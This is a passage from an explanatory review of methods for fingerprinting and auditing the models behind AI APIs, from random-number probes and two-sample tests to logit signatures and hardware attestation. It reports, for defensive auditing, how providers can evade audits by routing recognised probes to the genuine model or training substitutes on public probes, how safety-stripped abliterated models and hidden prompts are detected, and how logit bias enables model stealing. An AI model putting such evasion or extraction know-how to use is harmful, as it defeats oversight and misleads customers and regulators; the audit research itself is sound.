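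In the closed-set test, FLIPS identified the correct instance 77% of the time from 32 queries, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 60% with eight queries and 83% with 64. For comparison, Richardeau and colleagues retrained *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which identifies models from eight specially written questions, and its accuracy was at most 33%. This comparison favours FLIPS, because LLMmap was built to ignore changes in settings and had only 40 training samples per instance.

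The table shows recall, the share of test samples that FLIPS identified correctly from 32 queries, for several kinds of instance.

| Kind of instance | Recall |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| Evil-confidant prompt | 86.2% |
| Conservative persona | 57.3% |
| Liberal persona | 55.0% |
| 4-bit quantisation, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 86.6% |
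| 8-bit quantisation, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 60.7% |
| Refusals removed | 75.4% |

Sequences generated at low temperatures are easier to recognise because a low temperature strengthens the model's biases and so reduces random variation. FLIPS rarely identified the wrong base model. Most of its errors were confusions between instances of the same model with different system prompts or quantisation.

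### Why the reported accuracy fell

The first version of *FLIPS* reported much better results, with 96% accuracy in the closed-set test and 90% in the open-set test. Richardeau and colleagues corrected these figures in November 2026, after three researchers from another laboratory reported an error in the data processing. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page for *FLIPS* still gives the original figures, and *Forty Questions* (2026), another fingerprinting paper, repeats them.

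Some of the NIST tests return no value for certain sequences, such as those with far more ones than zeros. The original code filled each gap with the average for that instance, which it computed before separating the training data from the test data. An instance's training and test samples therefore shared filler values that could reveal the instance's identity. About 2% to 3% of the values were missing, but on average about 77% of the samples had at least one missing value. Without this leak, the original method's accuracy with eight queries fell from 96.2% to 24.6%, below LLMmap's. Richardeau and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using more training data, adding statistics and choosing the model and instance in two stages.

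The correction also removed the first version's finding that instances with less random output were easier to identify, which had seemed to explain the method. Less random output causes more tests to return no value, so it had produced more name tags. With the error fixed, the rank correlation between randomness and recall is −0.06, practically zero. Uneven probabilities are still necessary for a fingerprint, but a more uneven instance isn't necessarily more distinctive.

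### Instances that are not on file

The open-set test is closer to a regulator's real situation because a provider can write a new system prompt at any time. Richardeau and colleagues withheld 23 of the 237 instances from training and checked whether FLIPS would flag them as unseen. It flagged 41% of the samples from unseen instances (its recall), and 23% of the samples it flagged came from unseen instances (its precision). In a batch of 1,000 samples with the same mix as the test, about 96 would come from unseen instances. FLIPS would flag about 39 of them, along with about 133 samples from instances it was trained on.

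This is 2.4 times as precise as flagging at random, but too weak for a routine alarm. Unseen instances are hard to detect because most of them are very similar to a known instance. For 91% of the unseen samples, the known instance that FLIPS ranked as most likely differed from the true one in just one attribute, such as the system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues removed these similar instances from the reference set, the AUC for detecting unseen instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

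### Models edited to remove refusals

The result most relevant to AI safety involves the five models that were abliterated, meaning their makers edited the weights directly to suppress refusal. A fingerprint that only tracks ownership might not distinguish a dangerous edited copy from its approved original. In a trial by Richardeau and colleagues, the standard version of LLMmap generally identified abliterated models as their originals, as it was designed to do.

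FLIPS correctly identified the abliterated instances 75.4% of the time, about the same as its average over all instances. Editing out refusals evidently also measurably changed how the models respond to requests for random bits, which have nothing to do with harm. However, the sample is only five models, and Richardeau and colleagues note that FLIPS still confused some of them with their originals.

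FLIPS also had hundreds of labelled answers from each abliterated model. It learned the pattern in each model's bits, and the information that the model doesn't refuse came from the label. A classifier could recognise a newly abliterated model only if abliteration left a similar trace in the bits of many different models, which the experiments don't test. If a new abliterated model were as hard to flag as the average unseen instance, FLIPS would miss it more than half the time and might well mistake it for the approved original.

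### What the order of the numbers adds

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a model from a single long answer. They asked 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for 294 integers between 1 and 355, in Chinese, Japanese or English. Their benchmark, NumPrint, contains 5,036 such answers. In a closed-set test on 756 of them, their classifier identified the right model 92.72% of the time. Always guessing the most common model would have been right 13% of the time.

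A long answer shows the order in which a model gives numbers as well as how often it gives each one. The sequences 17, 42, 17, 42 and 17, 17, 42, 42 each contain both numbers twice, but a model that tends to alternate would produce the first far more often. The classifier therefore computes 944 statistics of the sequence and also uses an attention layer to relate each number to those before it. Accuracy fell to 91.27% without the attention layer, a difference of 11 answers out of 756, and to 87.43% without the statistics.

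Order may matter more than the small loss from removing the attention layer suggests, because many of the 944 statistics also describe order, such as the size of the jumps between neighbouring numbers. Naive Bayes, a simple method that normally uses only how often each number occurs, is a better comparison. It reached 84.66%, so frequencies alone seem to identify most of the models. Order might account for up to eight more percentage points, though some of that gap could come from the better classifier.

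The classifier was usually more accurate with more data. Its accuracy was 50% with the first 32 integers of an answer, 84% with the first 128, and 97% with four complete answers. But extra answers did not help it distinguish some closely related models. It mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57% of cases with one answer and 78% with five, probably because combining answers reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

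With one answer, the classifier picked a model from the right developer 97.6% of the time, far above Bruckner's 59.5% for families. But the tasks are very different, because Meng and colleagues' classifier had been trained on other answers from the same model, whereas Bruckner had to infer a model's family only from other models in it. Meng and colleagues also didn't control the system prompts, settings or interfaces used to collect the answers. If one model's answers mostly came through one interface, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that interface.

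### Several short answers instead of one long one

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use much shorter answers. Their method, IRIS, prompts a model for a coin flip, a digit, an integer or a short sequence, computes 179 statistics of the answer, and classifies it by a vote of many decision trees (a random forest). When prompting for eight random digits, IRIS identified 17 models on OpenRouter with 68% accuracy from one query and 98% from 32.

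Zhang and colleagues find that the evidence grows with the number of separate queries, but that asking for longer answers doesn't consistently help. Separate queries are independent draws from the model's distribution, whereas each symbol within an answer depends on the symbols before it. Meng and colleagues' gains from longer sequences don't contradict this, because they read further into answers that the models had already written. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the length that the prompt asked for, which can change the answer from its first symbol. At a temperature of zero, a model normally repeats its answer, so asking again adds nothing.

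IRIS is meant to detect when a provider substitutes a cheaper model, so it should ignore temperature changes that FLIPS would treat as a new instance. After a temperature change in one test, IRIS estimated that 4% of the answers came from another model, compared with 53% when Zhang and colleagues swapped the model.

### Recognition without prediction

Richardeau and colleagues compare their fingerprint to a licence plate. If a regulator has already tested a configuration for toxic or biased answers, a match lets the regulator look up the results instead of repeating the tests. The random bits only identify the configuration, so all the information about its behaviour comes from the earlier tests.

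The size of a difference between fingerprints is also a poor guide to its importance. FLIPS had the most trouble recognising the conservative and liberal personas, which Richardeau and colleagues chose because earlier research had found that they strongly shift a model's stated opinions. It most reliably recognised a temperature of 0.4, which makes a model's answers more predictable without giving it new opinions. None of the four fingerprinting studies tests whether models with similar number preferences also respond similarly to other prompts, such as a request for help with a crime.

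The preferences may fade as models improve. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers if they use tools or work through a random number algorithm step by step. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because an answer that follows reasoning comes from a different process. An observer could tell from truly random answers that a generator was involved, but not which model had called it.

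The best possible result for a configuration that nobody has measured is a correct report that it is unseen. Suppose a provider releases an updated model with a new system prompt. Its random numbers may show that something has changed, or that the most similar known model is last month's version, but a regulator still has to send it harmful requests to find out whether it refuses them.

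## Checking which model an API is serving

An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. An investigator who suspects that the provider has swapped in a cheaper model or a quantised copy can identify which known model the endpoint most resembles, or test whether its outputs follow the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. The two methods can give different results. An 8-bit copy of Llama may be identified as Llama, because it still resembles Llama more than any other known model, but fail the distribution test because quantisation has changed its outputs.

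### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the distribution check as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, such as the weights that Meta published for Llama. The null hypothesis is that the reference distribution P and the API's distribution Q are the same. The test measures the distance between them by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar outputs are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples:

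MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are independent completions from P of one prompt, z and z′ are completions from Q of the same prompt, E is an average, and k is a similarity score called a kernel. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two completions have the same token.

Suppose each completion is a single token, P gives "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and Q gives each half the time. Two draws from P match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two draws from Q match with probability 0.5, and so do one draw from P and one from Q. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and it would be zero if P and Q were equal.

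This kernel compares completions one position at a time, so it can miss differences in which tokens occur together. If P produces "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and Q produces "A B" or "B A" with equal probability, each token is equally common at each position in both, and the MMD is zero. Kernels that detect such differences exist, but they need far more samples.

To decide whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the auditor pools the completions, repeatedly shuffles them between the two groups and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the measured one.

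Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 Wikipedia fragments, with an average of ten completions per fragment. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even though the Wikipedia prompts were unrelated to code.

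In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, serving four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both precisions the researchers accepted. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But on a coding benchmark, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap, so a large distance is a limited guide to how much worse a model performs.

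### One response per prompt

Sending the same prompts repeatedly could reveal an audit to the provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt to the API only once and take the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The auditor also runs the claimed model locally and generates 100 responses to each prompt. Each response, including the API's, is scored by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks under the local model, where the most likely next token has rank 1, the second most likely has rank 2, and so on. The auditor then calculates r, the share of local responses that score below the API's response, breaking ties at random. If both models are the same, the API's response is another draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

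The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the values of r from n prompts depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the perfectly even values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give about 0.02. The values 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, because the API keeps choosing tokens that the reference model considers unlikely.

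Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that substituted another model on anywhere from none to all of the requests, and averaged the rank test's power over these proportions. For three 4-bit models, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test averaged 0.21 to 0.63. For hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, for which the rank test averaged 0.05. Both tests used 100 API calls, but the rank test also used 10,000 local responses, which are only available if the model's weights are public.

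The rank test is less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. One provider omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position and made the MMD test reject the endpoint every time. With the space restored, the MMD test rejected the endpoint only 21% of the time.

### Forty one-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech tries to identify models using everyday requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only", taken from a census of models' default answers. Most models give similar answers, but their departures from the consensus tend to be consistent, so a model that answers "petrichor" where others answer "lavender" is likely to do so again.

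Parikh collected about eight answers to each of 96 questions from 94 models. A model's profile records how often it gave each answer. To identify an endpoint, he calculates a score for every model m by adding up, over the endpoint's answers,

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)].

Here n is the number of times that model m gave this answer to this question, N is the number of answers to the question in its profile, and V is one more than the number of distinct answers from all models. The model with the highest score is the best match. Suppose that V is 20, and that "petrichor" makes up five of the six answers in model A's profile and none of the six in model B's. A new "petrichor" adds log(5.1/8) = −0.45 to A's score and log(0.1/8) = −4.38 to B's, which multiplies the odds of A over B by 51. The added 0.1 is called a pseudocount. Without it, B's score would be minus infinity, and a single unusual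 answer could rule out the correct model.

With one answer per question, this method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from 10 questions, 78.2% from 20 and 92.5% from 40, compared with 1.1% by chance. On a slightly smaller set of questions, 40 answers gave 92% accuracy with the likelihood score but only 65% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Bruckner used, because a single answer gives a poor estimate of a whole distribution.

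The method remained largely accurate when the models were deployed differently. Parikh queried ten of the models through another host, DeepInfra, under random code names, and the method identified all ten using the full set of questions. In a test of 14 models, adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and adding a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered some of the loss. When each model answered 31 questions four times, accuracy was 94% with the helpful-assistant prompt and 91% with the persona. The method can only choose among models it already has fingerprints for, and Parikh hasn't tested whether it could flag an unknown one.

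### The endpoint that served Gemma as Llama

In October 2026, Parikh used these questions to audit 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter. The calls cost $7.20. For 92 endpoints, the closest of the 94 profiles was the claimed model's. A separate test compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and flagged 22 as unusual, but 18 of these still matched the claimed model. Some such differences arise because only some providers turn on step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never at three others.

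| Claimed model | Closest profile | Rank of claimed model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st of 94 | Gemma 4 under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Claimed model with reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |

In a follow-up test, Parikh turned off reasoning at Kimi K2.5's other endpoints, and the three that returned usable answers were also identified as Kimi K2. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the original endpoint served Kimi K2 or served Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

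The Llama 4 Maverick case was much clearer. When the endpoint was asked for its name and maker, two of three responses named Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. Models can misidentify themselves, but the provider's bills gave independent evidence. Llama and Gemma use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same message has a different number of tokens in each.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
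|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for today's date | 20 tokens | 20 | 15 |
| Asks for any earlier instructions | 43 tokens | 43 | 40 |
| Asks for the model's name and maker | 24 tokens | 24 | 21 |

The token counts differ from Llama's by five, three and three, so a hidden prompt of fixed length can't explain them, because it would have added the same number of tokens each time. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Maverick that didn't specify a provider returned this endpoint's token counts, so ordinary customers were probably receiving Gemma too.

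Parikh reported the finding to the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but didn't explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October, the endpoint was no longer listed.

### How far to trust token counts

Billed token counts can also reveal text that a provider adds before the user's message. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message, which suggests a fixed prefix. The lack of a surplus does not rule out added text, however, since GPT-5 and several related models knew the current date even though only the question's 11 tokens were billed.

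Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts could show that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of models and calculated the difference between their counts for each text. Each pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If two models have the same tokenizer and differ only in a fixed hidden prompt, the difference is the same for every text, so the score is 1. A threshold of 0.725 correctly classified all 12 pairs used for development as related or unrelated.

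Chen then fixed the threshold and applied it to 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable results, because some endpoints limited the number of requests, refused them or omitted the token counts. The test recognised two of the four related pairs, a sensitivity of 50%, and rejected both unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%. The missed pairs were variants of Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4, probably because models with the same family name can have different tokenizers or message formats.

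This failure doesn't undermine the Maverick finding, because Parikh compared the endpoint with specific models rather than a family, and the token counts agreed with its one-word answers and how it identified itself. But a dishonest provider could rewrite the counts, so they are only useful against one that hasn't thought to do so.

### Hidden prompts and false accusations

Added prompts cause a more serious problem for equality tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared five small models with and without a system prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. If a test rejected equality, an auditor who took that as evidence of a different model would be making a false accusation.

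| Method | False rejections out of 15 |
|---|---|
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted as an equality test | 3 |
| AgentProv | 1 |

The single space alone made the MMD test reject three of the five models. Such additions are common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% had token counts that didn't match the model's official message format, sometimes because of a hidden system prompt.

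AgentProv compares which tools a model chooses instead of the words it writes. Each of 20 prompts offers several tools that could do the same job, such as calendar programs with different names, and the auditor sends each prompt 50 times. The tools appear in random order and have descriptions of similar length. The method then applies an MMD test to how often the model picks each tool. It distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models tested and never judged a model to be different from itself.

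A system prompt can change the distribution of a model's outputs, so the tests that rejected the models with added prompts were right that the outputs differed. That difference doesn't show that the weights have changed. But a test that ignores system prompts could miss a prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training, which the rank-based test detected well.

### What log-probabilities reveal

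Auditors can learn much more from an API that returns log-probabilities as well as text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and average its log-probability to smooth out small random variations. This method detected one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary also carry a signature of the model's final layer. That layer produces v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying a fixed v × d matrix W by a hidden state h of d numbers. Since d is usually in the thousands and v can exceed 100,000, the logits can't vary freely.

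Suppose that v is 4 and d is 2, and that the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden state (a, b) then gives the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). For example:

- (2, 1) gives (2, 1, 3, 1).
- (−1, 3) gives (−1, 3, 2, −4).
- (1, 4) gives (1, 4, 5, −3), which is the sum of the two lists above.

Every output is a combination of the first two, so all outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane within the four-dimensional space of logits. In general, the rank of W is at most d, so its outputs span at most d dimensions. This holds for any prompt, including random tokens, because the prompt affects only h. If the third row of another model's W were (2, 1), the hidden state (2, 1) would give the logits (2, 1, 5, 1). These lie outside the first model's plane because the third logit isn't the sum of the first two.

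Log-probabilities differ from logits by the same amount for every token in a list, so the auditor can remove the difference by subtracting the list's average. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected such lists from one-token prompts until new lists stopped adding dimensions. Small open-weight models stopped at exactly d dimensions. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo stopped between 4,600 and 4,650, and they guessed that d was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had added the rest. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the complete final matrix of two older OpenAI models, apart from some unavoidable mathematical ambiguities, for less than $20.

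The subspace can help distinguish a changed prompt from changed weights. A new system prompt alters h but not W, so the outputs change but stay in the same subspace. Full fine-tuning also alters W, which moves the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues could match an output of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, to the exact stage of training that produced it. But a harmful fine-tune that doesn't change W leaves the subspace the same, so an unchanged subspace doesn't show that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

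### From a subspace to an ellipse

A provider could fake the subspace signature, because anyone with API access can collect enough outputs to work out the subspace and then adjust another model's outputs to fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson et al., 2026) describes a further constraint that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden state just before multiplying it by W, which gives it a fixed length. Possible hidden states therefore lie on a sphere, and W stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions.

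In the example above, suppose that normalisation gives every hidden state a length of 1. The state (0.6, 0.8) is allowed, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and it gives the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2). The logits (0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 0) lie in the correct plane, but they would need the hidden state (0.6, 0.6), whose squares sum to 0.72, so they are not on the ellipse and the model could not have produced them. To check a real output, the verifier reverses the final layer and tests whether the result has length 1.

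Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the others' subspaces. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than any other model's outputs were. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

Working out an unknown ellipse takes about d²/2 outputs, compared with d for the subspace. By one estimate, collecting enough outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost over $150,000, and fitting the ellipse of a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years with the implementation used. Faster algorithms might change this, because the difficulty grows only as a power of d, which provides no cryptographic guarantee. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines one layer deeper and finds that the hidden states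 may have fewer degrees of freedom than the subspace's dimension suggests.

The main obstacle to an ellipse check is that it needs log-probabilities for at least d tokens, while most APIs return only a few or none. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock for none. Users of some APIs could get around the limit with a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. They could push any token into the top few, read its log-probability and subtract the effect of the bias. Several major providers removed or restricted this feature after researchers showed what they could learn from it. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) knew of only one major commercial provider, OpenAI,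 that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

### Random variation and evasion

An API can give different outputs for the same prompt even when it is serving the advertised model. The order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and the resulting rounding differences can change the next token. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, always choosing the most likely token, and found that the outputs never matched exactly. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a model's outputs normally vary across hosts before treating a small difference as suspicious.

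A dishonest provider can also substitute another model on only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's responses with those of an 8-bit copy, the MMD test rejected the endpoint no more often than it would reject an honest one. AgentProv could no longer detect GPT-4o-mini served as GPT-4o once the genuine model handled half of the requests. Wang and colleagues point out that mixing in the genuine model limits how much a cheating provider can save, but half the saving might still be worthwhile.

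A provider that recognises the probes can pass the test by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Random tokens would be especially easy to spot, since few customers send them. A provider could also train a substitute model to pass a fixed set of public questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 of their prompts. The small model passed the test on those prompts but failed on 12 new ones, which suggests that auditors should keep some probes secret and replace them regularly. Parikh also recommends keeping a secret reserve of questions, but hasn't tested whether it would work.

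### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably catch a determined provider, and propose hardware attestation instead. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and can sign a record of the code and weights it loaded. A customer could compare this record with the model's published identity. Unlike a statistical test, this would detect even a substitution that barely affected the outputs.

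In tests of Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip, protection reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 15% and increased the wait for the first token by 9% when the model handled one request at a time. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, token generation slowed by 3% and the wait increased by 16%. Adoption is the larger difficulty, because providers need suitable hardware and have to agree to take part, the serving software has to be open to inspection, and someone has to publish a trustworthy digital digest of the weights. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

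Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they have been too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents a proof-based method designed to add little overhead for honest providers. Part of the motivation is that a provider can overstate the number of tokens it processed without leaving a trace in the model's answers.

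## Adversarial inputs as fingerprints and as a measure of similarity

Besides using random or human-written probes, an investigator who has a model's weights can compute a probe by searching for a small change to an input that makes the model err. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it transfers to a second model if that model also errs on it. The rate of transfer between two models is a possible measure of their similarity. An adversarial example that transfers to copies of a model but not to unrelated models can also serve as a fingerprint.

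### Computing an adversarial example

The loss J(x, y) measures how wrong a classifier's output is for an image x with the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x lists how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Suppose a linear classifier outputs "cat" whenever w·x is positive, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). The input (1, 1, 1) scores 1.5, so the output is "cat". The attack increases the loss by lowering each value that has a positive weight by ε and raising each value that has a negative weight by ε. With ε = 0.5, the input becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the score falls to −0.25, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

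The same altered input also lowers the score of a second model, with weights (1.5, −1, 1), from 1.5 to −0.25. But it raises the score of a third model, with weights (2, 1, −1.5), from 1.5 to 1.75. All three models agree on the original image, but the attack transfers only to the second, whose weights have the same signs as the first model's.

Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If an image has 10,000 pixels with equally large weights, the attack's contributions add up to 10,000 units, while random ones typically add up to about √10,000, or 100.

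### How far apart the boundaries lie

The usual explanation of transfer is that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this on handwritten digits with two simple classifiers (logistic regression and a support vector machine) and a neural network. They moved in a straight line from a test image until the model's answer changed, and recorded the distance. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' distances along the same line.

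They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest real image of another digit, and towards an image of random pixels. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. In most cases, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For one pair of neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. Their attacks changed the image by 5 units, which would normally cross both boundaries. Training the second network to resist attacks increased the gap between the boundaries to only 0.63 units.

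Transfer is also more likely if many directions lead to an error. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled one simple network, of which about 25 also fooled another. For two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, the figures were only 15 and 2. They also built a variant of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, which shows that two models can both be accurate and easy to attack without sharing weaknesses.

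### Why transfer can be asymmetric

A common objection to measuring similarity by transfer is that similarity is symmetric but transfer is not. Attacks computed on model A may fool model B more often than attacks computed on B fool A. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply that boundaries should be compared one example at a time. An adversarial example transfers exactly when a boundary in the second model separates the original image from the altered one.

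For instance, suppose that model A's boundary is 1 unit from an image and model B's is 2 units away in the same direction. An attack that stops just past A's boundary, at 1.1, does not fool B, but one that stops just past B's, at 2.1, also fools A. The attack transfers only from B to A, even though the gap between the boundaries is the same in both cases.

This answers the objection, but it makes the claim true almost by definition, since every change of answer is a boundary crossing. Katzir and Elovici's explanation of why the boundaries lie where they do is more informative. They attribute the positions to the training data, the algorithm and, where data are sparse, the random initial weights.

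To test the role of initialisation, they trained a network on handwritten digits and another 100 that differed only in their initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of the 100 networks that each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02 on average across examples made from the same image. Transfer therefore depends much more on the image than on the particular alteration, so a similarity score could change considerably with the choice of images.

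Whether an attack transfers also depends on how much it changes the input. An attack on a robust model needs large changes, which will fool most weaker models whether or not they are similar. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, therefore measured how large a change each attack needed. Their score is 1 if a transferred attack needs the same size of change as one computed from the target's own weights, and 0 if it needs the same size of change as one found using only the target's answers. Across 48 classifiers, the average score was below 0 when they excluded source models with an architecture similar to the target's. Models with similar architectures usually scored higher, at nearly 0.7 for the compact networks MobileNetV2 and RexNet.

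### Similarity scores based on transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, remove the asymmetry by averaging the two directions. Their score, SAT, uses the n images that both models classify correctly. If x_A and x_B are the versions of image x altered to fool A and B, then

SAT(A, B) = log max{ε_s, (100 / 2n) Σ [1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y)]}.

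Each 1(…) equals 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't, and the small constant ε_s prevents taking the logarithm of zero. If 60% of A's adversarial examples fool B and 40% of B's fool A, the average is 50% and the score is log 50 = 3.91. The maximum score is log 100 = 4.61.

Hwang and colleagues compared 69 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% to limit the effect of differences in quality. They also retrained two architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S, in several ways.

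| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Training regime, such as the type of supervision | 3.27 | 3.44 |

The average score between the 69 architectures was 2.73 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%, compared with nearly 70% for models that differ only in their initialisation. The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer or a third type called MLP-Mixer) contributed most to the differences. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or normalisation, while efficiency-oriented convolutions made little difference.

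SAT is therefore good at detecting a different architecture and poor at detecting a different seed, which is almost the reverse of SeedPrint. Because there is no independent measure of similarity to check SAT against, Hwang and colleagues tested whether averaging two models' outputs helps more when the models are dissimilar, since it helps most when they make different errors. The correlation between SAT and this benefit was −0.32 over 2,346 pairs, which is in the expected direction but explains only about a tenth of the variation.

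*ModelDiff* (Li and colleagues, 2021) measures the distance between a model's outputs for an original image and an altered version of it, rather than counting errors. The list of these distances for all the image pairs is the model's decision distance vector. Models with the vectors (0.7, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.5) count as similar because the same alterations have large effects on both. Each distance involves only one model's outputs, so the method can compare an animal classifier with a copy retrained to classify flowers.

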